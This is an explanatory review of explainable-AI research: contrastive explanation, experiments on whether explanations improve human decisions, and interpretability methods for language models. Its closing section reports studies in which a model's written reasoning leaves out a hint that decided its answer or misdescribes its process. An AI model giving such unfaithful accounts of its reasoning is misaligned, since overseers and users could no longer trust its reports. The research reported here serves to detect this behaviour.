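Miller suggests that programs could use these preferences to choose causes that people will find intuitive. But a lender's program that did this could give an applicant a true explanation that misleads her about what mattered most. A missed payment is unusual and within her control, so the program might mention it before her age, even if her age had lowered her score more.

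### Causes and probabilities

Miller argues that a statistical pattern seldom satisfies people as an explanation unless the explainer also gives a cause for it. In Miller's example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. She wants to know what she did wrong, or at least why the whole class did badly.

People also don't simply choose the explanation most likely to be true. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall described a woman called Cheryl who had gained weight and suffered from fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This may have been good reasoning, since three separate causes are unlikely to occur together. Tania Lombrozo therefore told participants how common the diseases were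 in a similar task. If one person in 1,000 has a disease that causes both of a patient's symptoms, and one in 20 has each of two independent diseases that cause one symptom apiece, then one person in 400 has both of those diseases. The pair is therefore two and a half times as likely as the single disease. In such cases, many of Lombrozo's participants still chose the single disease, and they chose the pair only when it was much more likely. The preference weakened when she told them the probability of having both diseases.

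This finding is awkward for machine learning, because models learn correlations. In Miller's example, the user then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. It replies that people had labelled almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data as spiders. This answer cites a statistical pattern, but it accurately describes how a learned model came to link eight legs with spiders.

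### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argued that explaining is a kind of conversation and follows the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for conversation in general. Speakers should say what they believe to be true, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear.

Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a boy accused of assault after a school fight. Participants read about George's character and the circumstances of the fight, then explained the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances. Both groups chose causes they thought the partner did not know, so they explained the same assault differently.

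Too much information can weaken an explanation. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, people predicted better grades for the one who studied 3 hours and worse grades for the one who studied 31. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, which suggests that people had assumed the facts were relevant. A chart of forty SHAP values might dilute the three that decided an application in the same way.

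A program that follows these rules has to track what its user knows. Alison Cawsey's EDGE system did this in the early 1990s by estimating a user's knowledge from their questions, although she tested it only informally on a few people. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) adopts Miller's view of explanation as a dialogue because art historians also interpret pictures through discussion.

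### Contrast in structural causal models

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turned the idea of a foil into a mathematical definition. He used structural causal models, in which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already defined causes. Such a model has a set of variables and, for each variable it explains, a function that calculates its value from others. For the arthropod program,

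label = F(legs, stinger, eyes, compound eyes, wings)

F gives a name if the five values match a row of the table, and "unknown" otherwise. The features cause the label, even though an animal's genes make it a spider.

Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count a set of values as a cause of an outcome if the values and the outcome both occurred, changing those values while holding others fixed would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller set meets these conditions. Under this definition, each of a bee's five features is a cause of the label "bee", because changing any of them changes the label.

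To define a cause of P rather than Q, Miller takes one group of variables, X, and compares their actual values, x, with alternative values, y. The pair (x, y) must meet five conditions:

- The values x are part of a cause of P.
- Q did not occur.
- In some possible case, the values y would be part of a cause of Q.
- No variable has the same value in x and y.
- X is as large as the other conditions allow.

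To explain why something is a bee rather than a fly, x is a stinger and four wings, and y is no stinger and two wings. x and y can't have any values in common, so legs and eyes, which are the same for both insects, are left out. This requirement comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that a contrastive explanation must cite a difference between the fact and the foil. Miller proves that replacing x with y would produce the foil.

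Dennis Temple had objected that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so the contrast adds nothing. Lipton disagreed, because people can often answer the contrastive question without knowing all the causes. For example, someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can explain why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly" without being able to list everything that led to "bee".

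Applied to the spider and the beetle, the definition gives all four differences, not just the legs. This is correct, because an animal with six legs and a spider's other features would be labelled "unknown", not "beetle". The contrast therefore leaves out only the stinger. Miller's definition of an explanation can shorten the answer further, because it leaves out causes the listener already knows. If a user has noticed the eyes and the lack of wings, the answer needs to mention only the legs. Taken strictly, this definition leaves nothing to tell a user who accepts the label and knows the whole table, because she can look up the features herself. A more general version, for people who do not know how the program works, allows the answer to include a rule, such as that spiders have eight legs.

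Miller also defines answers to "bi-factual" questions, which compare two real events. Doctors in intensive care, for instance, wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. CK could have asked a bi-factual question about why the score she received differed from the assessment the operator had acted on.

### Short answers from complicated models

If people seldom want the complete cause of a decision, a useful answer can be much shorter than the model. Suppose a lender's neural network uses 400 inputs. It rejects one woman's application and approves her sister's, and the two applications differ only in income and missed payments. If the network always gives the same output for the same inputs, those two inputs must account for the whole difference between the decisions. The lender can change one input at a time and rerun the network to see whether either was enough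 by itself. This answer is short and perfectly faithful to the network, and the lender gives up no accuracy to get it.

The same network may be very hard to explain to a regulator who wants to know how it treats applicants in general, so it has no single position on the explainability axis of DARPA's graph.

The example works because the sisters are alike. Lipton pointed out that a contrastive question makes sense only if the fact and the foil have similar histories. Two strangers' applications might differ in 300 inputs, and two photographs differ in almost every pixel. Contrast also does not name the features a network has learned. Miller proposes giving a program a separate symbolic model of its decisions, to use only for explanations. He accepts that this model may only approximate the program's decisions, which again raises the problem of fidelity.

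A loan applicant's most natural question may be why the lender refused her rather than accepting her, but that contrast may do little to narrow the answer. Lipton argued that answering "why P rather than not-P?" requires giving all the causes of P, and when a model has only two possible outputs, mentioning the other one rules nothing out. The lender could instead compare her with a similar applicant it accepted or with her own application from a year earlier, or give her a counterfactual explanation.

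In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much shorter explanations become when the question names an alternative, for programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, a robot fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was not in her office and that the robot prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. Answering "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" takes only two parts: the robot had its own card and preferred to use it.

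Winikoff then generated 1,000 random programs of this kind. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing while the full ones kept getting longer. This supports the idea that complicated systems can have short explanations, but these programs, unlike a neural network, already contain a list of named reasons to choose from.

### Testing contrastive explanations on people

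People did not always prefer shorter explanations. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group saw full explanations, another saw shorter, contrastive ones, and a third saw none. All the participants then compared the two kinds. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

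The choice of foil may explain one of these results. The contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. People who wondered why the robot had turned it at that moment got no answer.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17. However, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy, so the experiment does not show whether contrastive explanations help people notice mistakes. The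 analysis also excluded 27 people for giving inconsistent answers about trust, which is a concern because trust is one of the main results. In an earlier driving study that Winikoff cites, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding of a self-driving car, but they helped people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested two of Miller's findings, on contrast and selection, more directly. They asked lay people to rate six kinds of explanation in written scenarios. In one, a bank refuses a 67-year-old retiree a loan to renovate her home. Three of the explanations were contrastive, comparing the person with a hypothetical version of herself, with her own past, or with someone who got the opposite result. The others gave a complete list of causes or described people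 who got the same result.

The contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall, and ratings depended on the person, the setting and the mental effort involved. All three contrastive explanations were also brief, so their ratings may partly reflect how much they left out. The results are good evidence against adding a contrast to every explanation, but weaker evidence against answering the contrastive questions people ask, because the researchers chose the foils in both this experiment and Winikoff's.

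### Persuasion and completeness

An explanation can suit its listener without being true. Miller writes that if the aim is to create trust, persuading someone that a decision was right could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads people to act in a positive way. A lender could use the same reasoning to justify giving customers low-fidelity explanations, and the customers would have no easy way to find out.

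*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites research by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people notice when nobody gives them a reason but may accept a "placebic" one, which contains almost no information. "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" would be an example. The paper instead uses Miller's guidelines to design explanations that people can act on.

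Incomplete explanations also have drawbacks, even when everything in them is true. Miller describes an experiment in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied the correctness and completeness of explanations for song recommendations. People understood the system best when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to use. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for clarification more often when given them. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than correctness. A good contrastive answer is also correct and incomplete, but it responds to a particular question, so people may miss the omitted causes less.

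Miller limits his argument mainly to everyday explanations of particular events, rather than the general relationships that scientists study. Even for everyday explanations, the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber deny that every "why" question has a hidden foil. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but may want to know the whole chain of causes when they are merely curious.

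Auditors also need more than answers to particular questions. A doctor who is surprised that the pneumonia model rates an asthmatic patient as low-risk can ask why it did not rate him as high-risk, and a faithful answer will reveal the asthma rule. An auditor has to find such rules before they harm anyone, including rules about groups that nobody has thought to ask about. She can read all of a small additive model, but if she questions a neural network about one patient at a time, she cannot tell when she has asked enough.

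## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

A loan officer may like an explanation, understand the model better because of it, and still accept and refuse the same applicants as before. Experiments on explanations measure at least four outcomes:

- whether people like the explanation or say they trust the system
- whether they understand the model, for instance well enough to predict its output
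- whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong
- whether they make better decisions than they would without the explanation

Researchers call following a wrong recommendation over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. People can prefer or understand an explanation without making better decisions. DARPA's 12,700 participants, for example, preferred systems with explanations but did better with them only on some tasks, and Bell and colleagues tested understanding rather than decisions. A prediction can also improve a decision without an explanation, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the prediction's effect from the explanation's.

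### Seeing a model's formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

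The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, however, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw an eight-input black box. People with any version of the model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying it, because the model was more accurate than the average participant.

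The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the price it predicted was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers cut prices to a tenth to match ordinary American homes, had the same result.

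The researchers think that the extra numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, and two further experiments point to this cause. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price when they saw no warning, but it made no significant difference when they did.

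These participants were not property experts, and they used only one kind of model. The researchers could tell from the formula which apartments the model would overprice. They used it to look for flaws before anyone relied on the predictions, as a doctor might use the pneumonia model's curves. The formula did not help the participants with their own task, which was to judge one apartment after another.

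### People and AI as a team

Some studies report that explanations improve people's accuracy when the AI is much better at the task than they are. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI 87%. With the AI's help, including explanations, people reached 75%, so letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right. People who judged reviews earned a bonus for more than 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

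Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME had identified as supporting the answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw the answer and confidence score and 88% for those who also saw highlighted words. On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence score.

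On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes.

Explanations that a researcher wrote did not solve the problem, although people liked them. For the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw one version of these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

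People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites work by Chromik and colleagues in which people who engaged with explanations believed they understood them and became overconfident in their decisions. He also cites Eiband and colleagues, who found a similar effect with explanations that contained no useful information.

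### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce over-reliance with cognitive forcing, arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

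Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced one of three kinds of forcing: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI (%) | AI with explanation (%) | AI with explanation and forcing (%) |
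|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

Forcing more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their overall success hardly changed. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people succeeded about 72% of the time without forcing and about 67% with it. Forcing seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. The experiment doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because no group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations.

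People who preferred or trusted a version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they liked might therefore pick the one that led to the most over-reliance. Forcing also helped some people more than others. Those who enjoy mental effort got significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its substitute when the AI was wrong. Others got better at identifying the ingredient, but their improvement on the whole task was not significant.

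### The combined evidence

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between possible answers, and measured effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had AI advice without explanations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Bansal's beer task, where the standard deviation was about five percentage points, a gain of 0.09 would be less than half a percentage point.

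Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Haag also found no significant difference among explanations that list important inputs, explanations that show similar examples, and counterfactuals. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the analysis provides less evidence about readable models.

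Explanations may help more if people find out afterward whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

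Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared groups with and without it, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback also does not guarantee that explanations help, since they did not help Bansal's participants, who learned the right answer after every review. In lending, feedback is slow and incomplete, because a lender waits years to learn whether some loans will be repaid and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

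### Evaluative AI

Miller's survey had urged researchers to model explanations on those people give each other. In a 2023 paper, he concluded that the usual way of supporting decisions needed to change. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. This is evidence of what people like, but Buçinca's results are a reason not to assume that they would make better decisions with Prudence.

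Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. The system presents the evidence for and against any option the user wants to consider. It can also rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to recommend anything. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be one of seven conditions. The system highlights three plausible ones, and the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

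By contrast, an ordinary contrastive explanation gives the doctor reasons why the system chose one diagnosis over another, but not why the other might be right. Miller thinks this encourages people to fixate on the recommendation. He cites a study in which trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The most successful trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

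Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

### Weight of evidence

One way to build such a system is to calculate how strongly each fact supports each hypothesis. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

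weight of evidence = ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 80% of high-priced houses have good construction, compared with 20% of other houses. Good construction has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of a high price. Poor construction has a weight of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. A weight of zero means the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

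The weight of evidence is how much the evidence adds to the log odds of the hypothesis. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds of a high price are 1 to 2 before anyone looks at the house. Learning that the house is well built multiplies the odds by four, to 2 to 1, which raises the probability from one third to two thirds.

A simple system combines facts by adding their weights, which can count the same evidence twice. If newer houses also tend to be better built, a house's age and its build quality are partly the same evidence, so adding both weights in full overstates the evidence for a high price.

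*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with 302 people, who judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
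|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (%) | 73.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Under-reliance (%) | 17.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

For the two groups that could not see the prediction, over-reliance is how often their answers matched a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is how often they differed from a right one. Compared with seeing a prediction, seeing evidence for all three prices took no longer, reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about seven.

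The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave their answer and the result, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the other groups, but every group's average was worse than 0.25, the score for giving every answer a probability of 50%.

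The researchers had chosen the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, so over-reliance led to more mistakes than it usually would. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, the extra under-reliance would add about six mistakes per 100 decisions (0.9 × 6.6), while the lower over-reliance would prevent at most about two (0.1 × 20.6). At these rates, the evaluative approach would lead to more mistakes than a recommendation whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time. People might trust evidence from a better model more, so the real threshold could be higher, but the experiment doesn't justify withholding the recommendations of a very accurate model.

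Showing evidence instead of a recommendation does not protect people from the model's errors either. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price used it more than the other groups did, and many noticed when it was evenly balanced. But for one house whose correct price was high, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one, and everyone chose medium.

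### A trial with clinicians

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed for 18 months the developers of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital tried the system on nine infants. The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed.

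The developers therefore showed the clinicians only the risk score and waited for questions. The score for the second infant was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked what the model had detected in the video. The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of video. With the next infant, the clinicians replayed the section with the highest risk and noticed a clenched fist, which they knew was usually harmless without other signs.

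The hardest test was the eighth infant, whom the clinicians considered low-risk but the system gave a 76% risk of cerebral palsy. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of it but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI, because the clinicians could check the system's output against their own judgement. Unlike Miller's Prudence, the system did give a prediction. The clinicians saw it only after they had decided on treatment, much as some of Buçinca's participants had to decide before seeing advice. Nine infants are too few to show whether the graph improved diagnosis. The graph is a good example of a useful aid that does not reduce accuracy, since it shows the same model's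 output for shorter pieces of video. It does not explain any of the scores.

### When an explanation is worth losing accuracy for

A lender that gives up accuracy to get explanations benefits only if the explanations improve decisions by more than the accuracy lost. Suppose a black box judges 90% of applicants correctly and a readable model 88%. If staff always follow the model, the readable one causes two extra mistakes per 100 applicants. To make up for this, its explanations would have to help staff correct two of its 12 mistakes without leading them to overturn any correct decisions. If the explanations also led staff to overturn 3% of the correct decisions, staff would have to catch almost five of the 12 mistakes.

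The experiments give little reason to expect that explanations improve decisions enough to make up for lost accuracy. A gain of half a percentage point, like the one Haag's average implies for the beer task, would not offset a loss of two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants made no better decisions with a readable formula than with a black box, even though the formula was no less accurate. For decisions like these, giving up accuracy to get an explanation is probably not worthwhile. A lender could instead keep the model and show its confidence, flag unusual applications, or ask staff to record their own judgement first.

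A readable model can still improve decisions if someone corrects a flaw in it, such as the pneumonia model's asthma rule, before staff start using it. An experiment that measures how well people use a finished model cannot detect this benefit.

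## Language models and the cost of making them understandable

No readable model comes close to a large language model at writing text or answering questions. People who need software for these tasks therefore don't have the choice a lender has between an additive model and a black box that might gain a point of AUC. Researchers can only try to interpret the black box or train a neural network that is easier to interpret. They measure the trade-off by how much performance remains when a readable substitute replaces part of the model, or by how much extra computation a more readable design needs.

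Unlike a credit model, a language model can give a fluent answer when a user asks for its reasons, but the answer may not describe what the model computed.

### Sparse autoencoders

For each fragment of text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull apart the learned features that superposition mixes together in these numbers. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which each entry gives the strength of one feature and nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder D then tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises the average of

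‖h − D(z)‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder rebuilds some activations with a squared error of 0.5, using one feature at strength 3 and another at strength 1. The total is 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. Adding a third feature at strength 2 that cut the squared error to 0.4 would raise the total to 0.4 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.0, so training would discourage it. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features. To label a feature, researchers or another language model look at the passages that activate it most and work out what they have in common.

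Researchers can test the reconstruction's fidelity by putting it into the language model in place of the original activations and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. OpenAI tried this on GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Sixteen million features are also far too many for anyone to read, and they show what is present at one point in the network but not how the earlier layers computed it.

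The usual score for a reconstruction can hide such losses. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. Their autoencoder reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. Across the models they tested, the missed share ranged from 12% to 33%.

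They also trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same model, changing only the random starting values. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions did not reappear in another run. Removing the dominant direction before training largely fixed this. Across all features, however, only 44% to 68% recurred, so two auditors who examine the same model can get noticeably different lists of its features.

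A feature's label can mislead too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short", because a separate feature responds to that word instead. Anyone who used the first feature to detect words starting with S would miss "short".

### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder shows which features a layer contains, but not how one feature affects another. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary units, which processes each position separately. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces these blocks with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a block's output from its input. Researchers can then draw a graph for one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each active feature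 affected later features and the answer.

Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original only as far as the two agree. Barez and colleagues report a replacement model whose top prediction matched the original's about half the time. Agreement depends heavily on the text. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with it 98.7% of the time, but only on prompts for the memory tasks under study.

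The tools are improving. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that divides a fixed budget of active features among the layers as each prompt requires, instead of giving every layer the same number. This raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. The score is the share of the influence on the answer that passes only through readable features. The rest passes through error terms, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

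### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that a graph from a replacement model may partly reflect how researchers built the replacement. The OpenAI team instead trained language models whose workings people could study directly. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each unit has few connections to trace.

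These models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do each task with every other unit frozen at its average value. One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step finds the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

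Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence of high fidelity, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure that nobody had been looking for.

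Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers kept a model's size fixed and set more of its weights to zero, its circuits shrank but its predictions got worse. Plotting circuit size against prediction quality gives a Pareto front. Unlike DARPA's graph, this one has measured quantities on both axes, although circuit size is only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit. Wider models pushed the front outward, and widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gave it both smaller circuits and better predictions.

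The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Analysing them also takes people's time. The team picked three circuits that looked simple, and working out each one by hand took about a day.

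Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of a sparse model people could understand without choosing a task first. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the passages where this changed the predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule also worked on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on different text. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparsity helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable short description, and the rules describe when a weight matters, not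 what it does.

*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) limits the number of active units instead of the number of connections. Its units mostly respond to one recognisable thing each, and moderate increases in width made up for extreme sparsity. If this relationship holds for large models, making units readable could require far less than a hundredfold increase in computing.

### Building a model around named concepts

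The company Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how this model, Steerling-8B, works. The team compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to mark where they occur in the training text. Just before the output, the model splits its activations into three parts, so that

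score of a candidate text fragment = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learned the unnamed concepts on its own during training. Because the score is a sum, a user can see exactly how much each concept added to it. The layers that detect the concepts remain a black box, as in other concept bottleneck models.

On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts with a human label is lower. Each prediction can use up to 128 unnamed concepts but only 32 named ones.

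A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts do feed into the output through the sum, which partly answers the objection, but a concept could still leak information that its label doesn't describe. A better test is to strengthen a concept artificially and see whether the text changes to match. After the main phase of training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. Further training that included such interventions improved the results.

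The loss in accuracy is hard to measure. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. To isolate the effect of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that concepts reduce performance slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale.

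The researchers' trend lines are hard to accept as they stand, because they imply that with enough computing power, models with concepts would predict text better than models without them. The researchers suggest that the lines may be too steep because the concept library made up about 89% of the smallest models and held them back, which made the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. The library takes up only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it may well worsen that model's predictions only slightly. Checking this directly would require training a second model of the same size on the same text without concepts.

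### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it matches what led the model to its answer, so faithfulness is a form of fidelity.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews ways of testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Some researchers alter the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and check whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the written steps. Others add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out something that decided the answer.

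The results depend on the model and the task. *Lie to Me* cites one experiment in which three models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The experiment used only hints about what the user believed and a single set of exam questions. Even a model that mentions the hint may misdescribe the rest of what it did.

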